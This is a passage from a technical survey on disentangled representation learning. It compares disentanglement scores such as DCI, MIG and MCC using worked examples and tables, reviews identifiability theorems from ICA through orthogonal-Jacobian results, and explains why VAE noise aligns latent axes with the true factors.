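$D_i$ is 1 if coordinate $i$ is important for predicting only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. $C_j$ is 1 if only one coordinate contributes to predicting factor $j$ and 0 if every coordinate contributes equally. The overall disentanglement score weights each coordinate by its share of the total importance, so unused coordinates have little effect, while the overall completeness score is an unweighted average over factors. Informativeness is how accurately the regressors predict the factors. Disentanglement in this narrow sense corresponds to modularity, and completeness to compactness.

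Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) proved in *DCI-ES* that if a code has as many coordinates as there are factors, and all three DCI scores are 1 with a linear regressor, then the code consists of the standardised factors up to order and sign. With a nonlinear regressor, each coordinate is an invertible function of one factor, as the recovery definition requires. This nonlinear result holds only if the regressor is invertible and smooth, and if an importance of zero always means that the regressor ignores the coordinate. Some popular importance measures don't guarantee the last condition, because the importance of a coordinate that sometimes helps prediction and sometimes hurts it can average out to zero.

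Researchers who prove identifiability theorems usually report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 conference and journal papers from this area and found that 25 relied on MCC, against two for DCI. As *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes the procedure, one correlates every factor with every coordinate, pairs them off one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and averages over the pairs. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) writes this, for $d$ factors and $d$ coordinates, as

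$$\mathrm{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big|\mathrm{corr}(v_j,z_{\pi(j)})\big|$$

A coordinate equal to $a^3$ scores below 1 under ordinary correlation but scores 1 under rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) describes a "weak" MCC, which first applies the linear map that best matches the code to the factors. It therefore does not test whether the factors lie on the coordinate axes.

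Three other scores appear often in benchmarks. Like MIG, SAP measures the gap between the two best coordinates for a factor, but it scores each coordinate by how well it predicts the factor. Modularity measures how much information each coordinate has about factors other than its main one. The Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) measures how far the code moves, in the worst case, when one factor is fixed and others change.

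### A worked example

Suppose objects have two independent factors, colour and size, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A code stores colour in its first coordinate and size in both its second and third.

For colour, the first coordinate holds one bit and the others hold none, so the gap is 1. For size, the top two coordinates each hold one bit, so the gap is 0. The MIG is the average of these gaps, 0.5. DCI disentanglement is 1, because no coordinate helps to predict more than one factor. Completeness depends on how the regressor for size distributes importance between the two copies. If it splits the importance evenly, then $C_{\text{size}}=1-\log_3 2\approx0.37$, and the average with colour's score of 1 is about 0.68. If it uses only one copy, completeness is 1. Lasso, a form of linear regression that favours few non-zero weights, can return either solution, because its penalty is the same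 for both.

Rotating a perfect code with only two coordinates by 45 degrees turns the coordinates, up to scale, into colour plus size and size minus colour. Each has half a bit of information about each factor, so every gap is zero and MIG falls to 0. A linear readout still makes no errors, because adding the two coordinates recovers size and subtracting them recovers colour.

The table gives the scores for these codes, assuming unlimited data and evenly split importance. It also includes a code that stores both factors in one coordinate, as twice the colour plus the size, and has only noise in the other.

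| Code | FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour; size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour; size; size | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.5 (chance) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Both factors in one coordinate; noise | 0.5 (chance) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

In the last row, MIG is perfect even though one coordinate controls both colour and size. This is because the packed coordinate contains all the information about both factors, and no other coordinate contains any. Chen and colleagues introduced MIG to detect rotated and duplicated codes, and it detects both, but it measures completeness rather than disentanglement in Eastwood and Williams's sense.

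### How far the scores agree

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues compared the scores on more than 14,000 trained VAEs in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). All the scores except Modularity and, to some extent, IRS ranked the models similarly on dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes, and on two of its three variants. Agreement was only mild on the other data sets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed closely with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

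The second pairing is surprising, given how differently the two scores treat the codes in the table. Locatello and colleagues investigated it by splitting each score into two stages. The first stage estimates a matrix of how strongly each coordinate relates to each factor, using, for example, mutual information or a regressor's importances. The second reduces that matrix to one number. When they used the same matrix in every score's second stage, MIG agreed most with SAP and DCI completeness, as the formulas suggest, and less with DCI disentanglement. So part of the original agreement came from how the scores estimate the matrix. Another part comes from the models, because the VAEs they trained learned codes with one coordinate per factor, or codes in which everything was mixed, more often than codes that spread a single factor across several coordinates, and the scores agree on the first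 two kinds.

For individual models, the choice of score can change which one ranks higher. Locatello and colleagues show traversals from two models of simple three-dimensional scenes that look about equally disentangled. One is a FactorVAE, and the other is a VAE with a penalty on correlations between coordinates. The FactorVAE has a higher MIG than the other VAE (0.66 versus 0.33) but a lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 versus 0.94). They think the other VAE may be the better model, because one of the FactorVAE's traversals slightly changes the object's shape when it should not.

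IRS tests restrictiveness, while the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores test consistency. Locatello and colleagues note that the two properties should be equivalent when the factors are independent, but in their models IRS correlated only weakly with the other two scores. They suspect the cause is how IRS is computed, which seems likely because IRS uses the largest deviation and the other scores use averages.

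### Known factors

Every score so far requires knowing the true factors. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores also require generating new pictures with one factor held fixed, which is easy with a graphics program but impossible with a folder of celebrity photographs. MIG and DCI can use an ordinary labelled sample, but it must be large. Locatello and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of models each time they recomputed a score with 10,000 labelled examples, but the rankings were much less stable with 100.

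An evaluator who uses labels also has to commit to a particular list of factors. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with a resistor, described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance follows from temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so a code with only temperature and current has lost nothing. None of the scores they tested reliably distinguished codes that omit a redundant quantity like voltage, which depends jointly on two others, from codes that omit an independent one. MCC had the more basic problem of averaging only over the pairs it forms, so a code that kept only one factor out of ten still scored 1.

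Correlated factors can make disentanglement scores too high or too low. Joshi and colleagues mixed the factors linearly, then increased the correlation between them without changing the mixing. MCC rose as high as 0.97 for a thoroughly entangled code, because when all the factors rise and fall together, almost any mixture of them correlates with each one. DCI disentanglement fell close to zero even though the code had kept all the information, which made it hard to distinguish from a useless code. Linear readout accuracy was unaffected, but it cannot distinguish the ideal code from a rotated one, whether or not the factors are correlated.

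### Scores along other directions

MIG, DCI and the FactorVAE score are all computed one coordinate at a time, so a model scores low if its factors have clear directions that are not axes. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker adapted MIG and the FactorVAE score to such models in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025). They fix one factor, encode a batch of pictures, and find the direction, axis or not, in which the codes vary least. They repeat this with other values of the factor and combine the results into one direction per factor. They then project the codes onto these directions and compute MIG as usual.

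Measuring MIG along the fitted directions changed the ranking of the models. On simple three-dimensional scenes, β-TCVAE had the highest ordinary MIG, at 0.40, but rose only to 0.46 along the fitted directions. The AVAE rose from 0.08 to 0.67. It is an autoencoder that matches the overall distribution of codes to the prior, and nothing in it ties factors to axes. Its gain was much smaller on dSprites, from 0.02 to 0.20.

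These directions come from the labels, so a high adjusted score doesn't mean that someone without labels could find the factors. The procedure also looks for a combination of coordinates that stays constant when the factor does, which gives a reading direction but not necessarily an editing direction. This is only a minor problem for the AVAE. Its code has six coordinates and its six fitted directions were almost perpendicular, so the two kinds of direction are nearly the same.

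### The choice of estimator

A model's disentanglement score can change with the regressor used to compute it. Eastwood and Williams scored four methods on pictures of a teapot that varied in colour and viewing angle, once with lasso, a linear regressor, and once with random forests, which average many decision trees. InfoGAN scored 0.75 with lasso and 0.91 with random forests, while the β-VAE scored 0.66 and 0.90, so InfoGAN's lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.01. One likely reason is that the horizontal viewing angle is circular. Several of the models' coordinates followed its sine or cosine, and a linear regressor cannot turn those back into an angle.

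Papers also differ in what they mean by "the code." Chen and colleagues computed MIG from the encoder's full distribution, including its noise, whereas Locatello and colleagues used only the means and sorted each coordinate into 20 bins. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) computed MIG both ways and found that the noise lowers it. Published values are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

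Small samples inflate some scores. Joshi and colleagues found that codes of pure noise could reach an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. MCC uses the best match among *m* coordinates, and with *n* samples the largest accidental correlation grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$. They advise against trusting MCC with fewer than ten samples per coordinate, and recommend reporting a random code's score alongside the real one. This matters most for large pretrained networks. A language model with 4,096 coordinates would need about 41,000 labelled samples, but evaluators often have a few hundred.

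Having many coordinates per factor also distorts the scores. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of coordinates from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, the DCI disentanglement of a linear mixture rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although the factors were as mixed as before. MCC was too low for codes that gave each factor its own group of coordinates, such as sine and cosine for an angle. It fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to 0.65 with ten, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1.

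### Scoring without labels

When the true factors are unknown, a model can be compared with other models instead. Sunny Duan and colleagues did this in 2020 with Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR). They train several copies of a model that differ only in their random starting weights, then compare every informative coordinate in one copy with every coordinate in another. The score is high if each coordinate has a single clear counterpart, regardless of order and sign. They reason that factors can be entangled in far more ways than they can be separated, so copies that agree have probably separated them. *ICE-BeeM* likewise computes MCC between pairs of training runs for photographs whose true factors are unknown.

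Agreement between runs shows that a result is reproducible, and a coordinate that disappears when the model is retrained is a poor candidate for a real factor. But the runs share the same architecture, objective and data, so they may all learn the same mixture of factors. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, is an extreme case. It gives the same answer every time on the same data, apart from signs and ties, so its runs would agree perfectly. Yet in Eastwood and Williams's teapot experiment, it had the lowest disentanglement score of the four methods (0.29 with lasso).

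Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound or the estimated total correlation, which are all available from training, predicted the disentanglement scores that require labels. They found no consistent pattern, so these quantities cannot replace those scores.

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, look at the decoder instead. They move one coordinate at a time and record how much each output feature, such as a pixel or a column of a spreadsheet, varies in response. This gives each coordinate $k$ a profile $A_k$ across the features, which they average over several training runs after matching up the coordinates. Their latent space separation index measures how little the profiles overlap:

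$$\mathrm{LSSI}=c_1c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\big\|\,|A_k|-|A_j|\,\big\|_1}{\sum_{k<j}\big(\|A_k\|_1+\|A_j\|_1\big)}$$

The factor $c_1$ lowers the index if the coordinates leave many features unexplained, and $c_2$ lowers it if only one or two coordinates account for most of the effects on the features. Two coordinates that affect entirely different features have a ratio of 1, and two with identical profiles have a ratio of 0.

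Lang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the index rises and falls with the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores. The factors were known for only two of their data sets, both simulated tables. On the larger one, the β-VAE ranks last of six models on the index and both labelled scores. On the smaller one, a VAE variant with the third-highest index (0.63) has the lowest β-VAE score, while the β-VAE has the lowest index (0.37) but the third-highest FactorVAE score.

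A more basic problem is that the index, like Matthes and colleagues' Type D independence, favours coordinates that affect separate features, so it would penalise even the ideal portrait code. It also ignores signs, so two factors with orthogonal effects can have identical profiles. On celebrity photographs, the best of the six models reached only 0.12. Lang and colleagues call the index a "non-causal" stand-in for scores that use the true factors.

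## What theorems say can be recovered from data

The scores in the last section compare a code with factors the evaluator already knows. A learner that sees only pictures may be unable to find those factors, however many pictures it gets. Without further assumptions, the factors are not identifiable, because models with different factors can produce the same distribution of pictures. Statisticians knew this more than a decade before the VAE.

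### Independent component analysis

The older version of the problem is independent component analysis (ICA), such as recovering the separate voices of people talking in a room from the mixed recordings of several microphones. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that the voices can be recovered, except for their order and original loudness, if the mixing is linear, the voices are statistically independent and at most one of them has a Gaussian distribution.

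The Gaussian is the exception because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation, so its coordinates stay independent. Two independent uniform factors behave differently. Their values fill a square evenly, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The diamond's coordinates depend on each other, because the vertical coordinate can barely vary near the left and right tips. A method that looks for independent coordinates can therefore rule out this rotation of the uniform factors, but it can't rule out any rotation of the Gaussian cloud.

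In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that nonlinear mixing removes this guarantee, because independent coordinates become too easy to construct. For example, given a list of places with their altitudes and temperatures, we can replace each altitude by its percentile, and each temperature by its percentile among places at the same altitude. The two percentiles are independent, however strongly altitude and temperature were related. Starting with temperature instead gives a different independent pair, and independence alone gives no reason to prefer either.

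### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues turned this into a theorem about disentanglement, which first appeared in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Suppose there are at least two factors, and their joint density is the product of their separate densities. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(v)$ has exactly the same distribution as $v$, and yet

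$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial v_j}\neq 0\qquad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

So every new coordinate responds to every old factor, which is as entangled as a code can be. The proof builds $f$ in four steps:

1. Convert each factor to its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting round cloud, using a matrix with no zero entries.
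4. Convert each coordinate back to a percentile, and then to the factor's original scale.

If the factors are already uniform, they are the same as their percentiles. The table shows how a 45-degree rotation moves three points.

| Factors | As Gaussians | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.50) | (0.99, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
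| (0.84, 0.84) | (0.99, 0.99) | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

Lowering only the first factor from 0.84 to 0.50 moves both new coordinates from 0.76 to 0.50. Raising only the second factor from 0.50 to 0.84 lowers the first new coordinate and raises the second. But the rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the new coordinates are independent and uniformly distributed over the square, just as the old ones were.

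Now suppose the original factors are an object's colour and size, and $g$ draws the object. A second generator can take the new coordinates, undo $f$, and then draw with $g$:

$$\hat g(\hat v)=g\big(f^{-1}(\hat v)\big)$$

Suppose one generator has separate factors for colour and size. A second generator can produce the same pictures equally often, even though each of its factors changes both. An encoder whose coordinates match one generator's factors is entangled with respect to the other's, and no one can tell from the pictures which generator made them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even infinitely many pictures would not help, whereas a simple nearest-neighbour classifier would learn the right answer from infinitely many labelled examples.

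The construction shows that replacing the Gaussian prior with a uniform one would not fix the axes in the opening example of the rotated portrait code, because a flexible generator can absorb the warping. Dropping the independence assumption doesn't help either. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model of this kind is unidentifiable with any prior that is the same for every picture.

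The theorem rules out a method that works for every generator, but a particular learner may still avoid an entangled code, and colour and size may still be recoverable from a particular collection of pictures. In the example, the function $f$ becomes arbitrarily steep near the edges of the square. If drawing an object from its colour and size is a gentle function, a bias towards gentle functions can favour colour and size over the warped coordinates. This works only if the learner has that bias and the real generator matches it, which is why Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs inductive biases about both the model and the data. The positive results that follow assume different biases.

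### A second observed variable

Khemakhem and colleagues assume that each picture comes with another observation $u$, such as a class label or a time index. The factors may depend on $u$, but given $u$ they must be independent of one another:

$$p(v\mid u)=\prod_i p(v_i\mid u)$$

A false model now has to reproduce the pictures separately for each value of $u$. Suppose $u$ indicates which of two photo sessions a portrait comes from, and that head angle and hair length are independent Gaussians within each session. If both have variance 1 in the first session, a 45-degree rotation of these two coordinates cannot be detected from that session. If their variances are 4 and 1 in the second session, the rotated coordinates have a covariance of 1.5 there (up to sign), so they are not independent and the rotation is ruled out.

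The general theorem requires an injective generator, meaning that different factor values never give the same picture. It also requires that, with $n$ factors that each have $k$ parameters depending on $u$, $u$ takes at least $nk+1$ values whose effects on the parameters are not redundant. Three portrait factors whose means and variances both change would need at least seven sessions. If some smoothness conditions also hold, the data determine the factors in the sense of the recovery definition.

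Variation in $u$ is not enough to recover the factors if they are Gaussian and $u$ changes only their means, because the same rotation then works in every session and the model learns rotated means. The variation has to change the shape of the distribution, not only its location.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the idea on artificial time series with 40 segments of 1,000 samples, in which a neural network mixed five factors. Their model, the iVAE, is a VAE whose prior depends on the segment, and it reached an MCC above 0.95. A plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE, whose priors did not use the segment labels, failed to recover the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof, so the theorem does not cover text, for example.

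Labels are often available, which makes the approach practical, but the assumption that the factors are independent given the label is harder to justify. Among people of the same age, hair length still varies with gender, so using age alone as $u$ would violate this assumption. Adding gender to $u$ removes that link, but every remaining link between factors requires another label, and someone who doesn't know the factors cannot check whether any links remain.

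### Pairs and sequences

Pairs of pictures that share a factor also rule out the warped code. Consider two objects of the same colour but different sizes, with factors (0.84, 0.50) and (0.84, 0.84). Their warped codes are (0.76, 0.76) and (0.50, 0.92), so neither coordinate stays fixed even though the colour does. If such pairs establish consistency, as Shu and colleagues define it, for every coordinate, the code is fully disentangled. This method requires somebody to know that the two pictures share a colour, or to arrange that they do, which is easy with objects on a laboratory turntable but hard with photographs from the internet.

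In video, an earlier frame can serve as $u$, so no extra data is needed. Each factor may depend on the past, but given the past, the factors must be independent of one another. A head that turns slowly while the light changes might satisfy this, but one that turns quickly and swings the hair would not, because the hair's next position depends on the same movement. The Gaussian exception applies here too. If each frame shifts only the expected values of the next frame's factors, with random steps of constant spread, Khemakhem and colleagues' assumptions still permit a rotation.

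Even when a theorem's assumptions hold, a learning algorithm can fail to recover the factors that the theorem says are recoverable. Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proposed in 2016, trains a classifier to recognise which segment of a time series a sample comes from. In theory, a perfect classifier must learn how each factor is distributed in each segment. Khemakhem and colleagues generated data in which a single observed variable was enough to identify the segment. The classifier became accurate without separating the factors, while the iVAE, which has to model all the observations, still recovered them.

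### Sparse connections between concepts

Other theorems restrict the generator, for example by assuming that each factor is connected to few other variables, as in the sparse Jacobians of Matthes and colleagues. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a hierarchy of concepts and justifies it by causal minimality, the principle of preferring the simplest causal model that explains the data. In this hierarchy, an abstract concept results from a suitable arrangement of its parts, so the arrows run from wheels, frame and handlebars to "bicycle".

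One sparsity condition is that, for every part, there are some wholes that have only that part in common. If cars and bicycles shared only wheels, a learner could isolate the concept of a wheel by comparing them. But if knights and horses always appeared together, it would learn a single knight-and-horse concept. Under this condition, and some others about invertibility and variety, each concept at each level is identifiable.

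The result depends on labels more than it may appear to, because the proof starts from text paired with each image, which acts as the variable $u$. Each element of the text identifies a block of the most abstract visual concepts, and the overlaps between blocks isolate single concepts. Those concepts then act as $u$ for the level below, and so on down to the details. The learned graph must also have no more arrows into each concept than the true graph has, and nobody knows that number for real images.

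Kong and colleagues apply the theorem to image generators by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of thousands. This creates another gap between the theorem and its use, because the autoencoders limit how many features are active in one picture, whereas the theorem limits how many connections a concept has. A feature could be active rarely and still connect to many others. When the researchers varied the autoencoder's limit for a picture of a cat, a loose limit gave a dense graph that was hard to interpret, and a very tight one left too few concepts to account for the cat's face. They chose a limit by looking at the graphs, since the true graph was unknown.

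### Orthogonal effects

A different restriction on the generator concerns the direction in which each factor changes the output. Independent mechanism analysis, which Luigi Gresele and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from the idea that the separate mechanisms behind the data do not influence one another. It expresses this as the orthogonality condition from the section on definitions, and measures violations by

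$$C=\sum_i\log\Big\|\frac{\partial g}{\partial v_i}\Big\|-\log\big|\det J_g\big|$$

where $J_g$ is the generator's Jacobian. The first term is the log-volume of a rectangular box whose sides are as long as the Jacobian's columns, and the second is the log-volume of the possibly slanted box that the columns actually span. The volumes are equal, and $C$ is zero, only when the columns are orthogonal.

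This is enough to reject the warped generator in a simple case. Suppose the data are two sensor readings, equal to the two factors, instead of a picture. The true generator has columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $C=0$. At the point (0.84, 0.50), the warped generator has columns of about (0.55, −0.91) and (0.55, 0.91). Their dot product is about −0.5, and $C$ is about 0.12.

Gresele and colleagues showed that orthogonality excludes certain false solutions of this kind. Later researchers proved identifiability for narrower classes of generator, such as conformal maps, which preserve angles. Simon and colleagues give a short argument for the conformal case. If both sets of factors are uniform, the function that converts one into the other preserves volume. If both generators are conformal, it also preserves angles, so it can only rotate, reflect or shift. The problem is then linear ICA, where a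 45-degree rotation is easy to detect because it turns the square into a diamond. But conformal generators are very restricted. With three or more factors, the only conformal maps from the space of factors to itself are combinations of shifts, rotations, rescalings and inversions, which turn a sphere inside out.

### Orthogonality with all combinations

Simon and colleagues extend the guarantee to much more general generators with orthogonal columns, and to dependent factors. They prove that independent factors are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian, and that dependent factors are identifiable if each has a bounded range and every combination of values within those ranges can occur. Both results assume an invertible generator that is well-behaved up to the limits of each factor's range, and a further condition, explained in the proof, on how the factors' effects change.

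The proof for dependent factors compares two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same pictures:

1. Let $h$ convert one model's factors into the other's. Because both generators have orthogonal columns, the Jacobian of $h$ at each point is a rescaling, followed by a rotation or reflection $R$, followed by another rescaling.
2. Stretch every factor to run from 0 to 1. All combinations occur, so both sets of factors fill a cube, and $h$ maps one cube onto the other. It takes faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
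3. This forces $R$ to do no more than reorder or flip the axes along every edge, and to stay constant there.
4. Edges in every direction meet at a corner. At the corner, therefore, $R$ does not change when any single factor changes.
5. The further condition is that $R$ cannot change only when several factors vary together. So all its derivatives vanish at the corner. The functions are real-analytic, meaning that their derivatives at one point determine them everywhere, so $R$ is constant throughout the cube. Each factor of one model is then a function of a single factor of the other.

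The proof depends on the condition in step 5, which is easy to overlook. For example, a rotation whose angle is proportional to $v_1v_2$ has angle zero along the two edges that meet at (0, 0), so it can't be detected there, but it mixes the factors inside the square. Simon and colleagues argue that such structure would be a mechanism belonging to no single factor, so it should not exist if the mechanisms are truly separate. However, the condition is formally about pairs of models, and it's hard to see how anyone would check it for real photographs.

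The requirement that all combinations occur is easier to judge. Factors may be strongly correlated, like altitude and temperature, provided that exceptions sometimes occur. However, an ordinary collection of photographs could not confirm that all combinations are possible, because nine factors with only ten distinguishable values each have a billion combinations. The bounded range also matters, because if the factors are neither bounded nor independent, one can squash an unlimited space into a cube along many different sets of axes, and the cube no longer identifies the right set.

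Orthogonality is the most doubtful assumption for natural images. Simon and colleagues treat it as part of the definition of a factor, not as something to verify in each data set. This keeps the theorem simple but leaves open whether the attributes an editor wants to control, such as head angle and hair length, change photographs in orthogonal ways. If they don't, the factors the theorem guarantees are different from those attributes.

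### The test on 720 flows

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows, invertible networks that can compute the exact probability of each observation. They generated data with three, six or nine factors, either independent or dependent, and passed them through either conformal maps or more general functions with orthogonal Jacobians. The dependent factors came from a mixture, typically 75% a complicated distribution and 25% a uniform one, so that every combination of factor values was possible. For each of the twelve kinds of data, they trained 30 ordinary flows and 30 with a penalty on $C$.

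All the flows fitted the data about equally well. The ordinary flows consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with the penalty often came close to perfect recovery, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. For six independent factors, the researchers also trained two kinds of VAE:

| Model | MCC | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
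| Ordinary flow | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Flow with orthogonality penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The ordinary flows' high informativeness shows that they kept nearly all the information about the factors, but they arranged it badly. Their MCC was 0.71, the same as for the code rotated by 45 degrees in the last section. The VAEs' intermediate scores fit Simon and colleagues' view that VAEs have a built-in tendency towards orthogonality.

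This is good evidence that the penalty can find the factors when the assumptions hold, but the researchers built the data to satisfy those assumptions, so the result doesn't show that they hold for photographs. Some flows with the penalty failed too, particularly with nine factors, because training got stuck in solutions where the space of codes had folded onto itself. The researchers describe an additional penalty that keeps the boundary of the space in place, but it requires some prior knowledge of the space's shape. Calculating the full Jacobian at every training step also takes too much computation for images, and they leave a more efficient method as an open problem.

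In further experiments, the researchers gave the flows the region that the factors filled, and the results depended on its shape. For most shapes, the flows recovered the factors up to rotations and reflections that leave the shape unchanged. A disc allowed many solutions because inversions can map it onto itself, and one crescent shape allowed exactly two.

Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they write that it "directly challenges" the theorem. Locatello and colleagues prove that every generator with independent factors has an entangled counterpart that produces the same pictures. Simon and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this counterpart lies outside the permitted class, as the warped generator did because its columns were not orthogonal. The ordinary flows illustrate the older paper's conclusion. They failed even though their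 data had all the structure that the new theorem requires, because nothing in the models favoured that structure.

### Local directions without a generator

All these results assume that one generator produces the whole data set from one list of factors. Many pretrained encoders come with no such generator and may give different images the same code. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) drops the assumption and looks for separate directions around one data point at a time.

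The method needs two ingredients. One is the probability density of the data near the point. The other is a metric, a rule for measuring the length of small steps in any direction. For a pretrained encoder, the metric can depend on how far a small change to the picture moves the code. The straightest paths through the point under this metric provide local coordinates $s$, but the coordinates can still be rotated freely. To choose a rotation, Cunningham uses the fact that if the coordinates are independent, the log-density is a sum of one term per coordinate, and so its mixed second derivatives vanish:

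$$\frac{\partial^2\log p(s)}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}=0\qquad\text{for } i\neq j$$

He requires this only at the point and calls the property pointwise disentanglement. A suitable rotation always exists and can be found by solving an eigenvalue problem for a matrix of second derivatives, corrected for the curvature of the space. The directions are unique, up to order and sign, if the eigenvalues are all different. In a flat space with Gaussian data, they are the directions that PCA finds. If the Gaussian has the same variance in every direction, all the eigenvalues are equal and no direction can be singled out, as in linear ICA.

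The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. The condition is necessary for independence but not sufficient, because a term such as $s_1^2s_2^2$ in the log-density makes the coordinates dependent without changing the mixed second derivative at the origin. The directions are also specific to one point. A direction that turns the head in one portrait may not continue into one that does so in another, so the method does not provide a single coordinate for head angle across a collection of portraits.

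Cunningham tested the method on artificial data from four kinds of space, each described in two coordinate systems, mostly with 32 factors. The method recovered the factors with an MCC of 1.00 in all eight cases. Linear ICA's score depended heavily on the coordinate system. On a torus, for example, it scored 0.99 with angles and 0.54 with sines and cosines. But Cunningham gave the method the correct density and metric, so the experiment tests the mathematics more than the ability to discover unknown factors. Recovery failed when the samples lay too far from the chosen point, and when the eigenvalues were nearly equal. For a typical pretrained encoder, the calculation needs third derivatives through the whole network and an explicit formula for the density of the data. Cunningham considers this too much computation at present, so whether the local directions in such encoders correspond to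 anything like head angle or hair length remains untested.

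## Why variational autoencoders often align with the factors

Trained VAEs often end up with one coordinate for an object's position, another for its size and another for its colour. The idealised VAE objective doesn't explain this, because it stays the same when the latent space is rotated. Nothing in the ordinary flows of the last section favoured one set of axes either, so they fitted their data without finding the factors.

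Many researchers attributed this alignment to the prior, which pushes the coordinates towards statistical independence. Simon and colleagues question whether this is enough, because the training objective of an ordinary flow contains the same penalty on total correlation as the VAE's, yet ordinary flows do not usually disentangle. They think the difference comes from the diagonal posterior, the VAE's usual encoder distribution with independent noise in each coordinate. Rolínek and colleagues had already worked out how this choice can select the axes.

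### How noise selects the axes

In a trained VAE, the coordinates usually fall into two groups: passive ones, which carry only noise and which the decoder ignores, and active ones, whose spread σ is much smaller than 1. Rolínek and colleagues call this the polarised regime, and it simplifies the KL term. For the active coordinates, the term reduces to the squared length of the mean code, which a rotation does not change, and the sum of $-\log\sigma_j^2$. If the code is rotated while the KL term is held constant, the product of the spreads is therefore fixed, so less noise in one coordinate means more in others. On five data sets, the simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the full one for at least 90% of training.

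The reconstruction error also splits in two. One part is the error from decoding the mean code, and the other is the extra error that the noise causes. Let $c_j$ be column $j$ of the decoder's Jacobian. If the noise is small enough for the decoder to be roughly linear over its range, the extra error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\|c_j\|^2$$

There are no cross terms, because the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. The model can now choose how to spend its budget. The cheapest choice makes $\sigma_j\|c_j\|$ equal for all $d$ active coordinates, so a coordinate with a strong effect on the picture gets less noise. The extra error is then

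$$d\,\Big(\prod_{j}\sigma_j^2\,\|c_j\|^2\Big)^{1/d}$$

Since the budget fixes the product of the spreads, only the product of the column lengths can still be reduced. Rotating the latent space changes these lengths but not the volume of the box that the columns span. The logarithm of the ratio of the product of the lengths to this volume is the quantity $C$ from the last section, which is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. The product is therefore smallest when the columns are orthogonal.

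For example, suppose a decoder has two coordinates and two outputs. The first coordinate changes the first output at a rate of 2, and the second coordinate changes the second output at a rate of 1, so the singular values are 2 and 1. The noise budget is $\sigma_1\sigma_2=0.01$.

| | Aligned code | Code rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71) |
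| Column lengths | 2 and 1 | 1.58 and 1.58 |
| Product of lengths | 2 | 2.5 |
| Cheapest noise variances | 0.005 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| Extra reconstruction error | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With the aligned code, the encoder can put most of its noise in the coordinate with the weaker effect, where it adds less error. In the rotated code both coordinates have the same overall effect, so neither is a better place for the noise, and the error is 25% higher. If the noise could be correlated, with variances of 0.0125 and a covariance of 0.0075, the encoder could use the rotated code with the same KL term and an error of only 0.04. The preference for the aligned code therefore comes entirely from requiring the noise to be uncorrelated.

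The alignment also depends on the two effects having different strengths. With singular values of 10 and 1, the products are 10 and 50.5. When both singular values are 1, every rotation has orthogonal columns and gives the same product, so the noise does not determine the axes.

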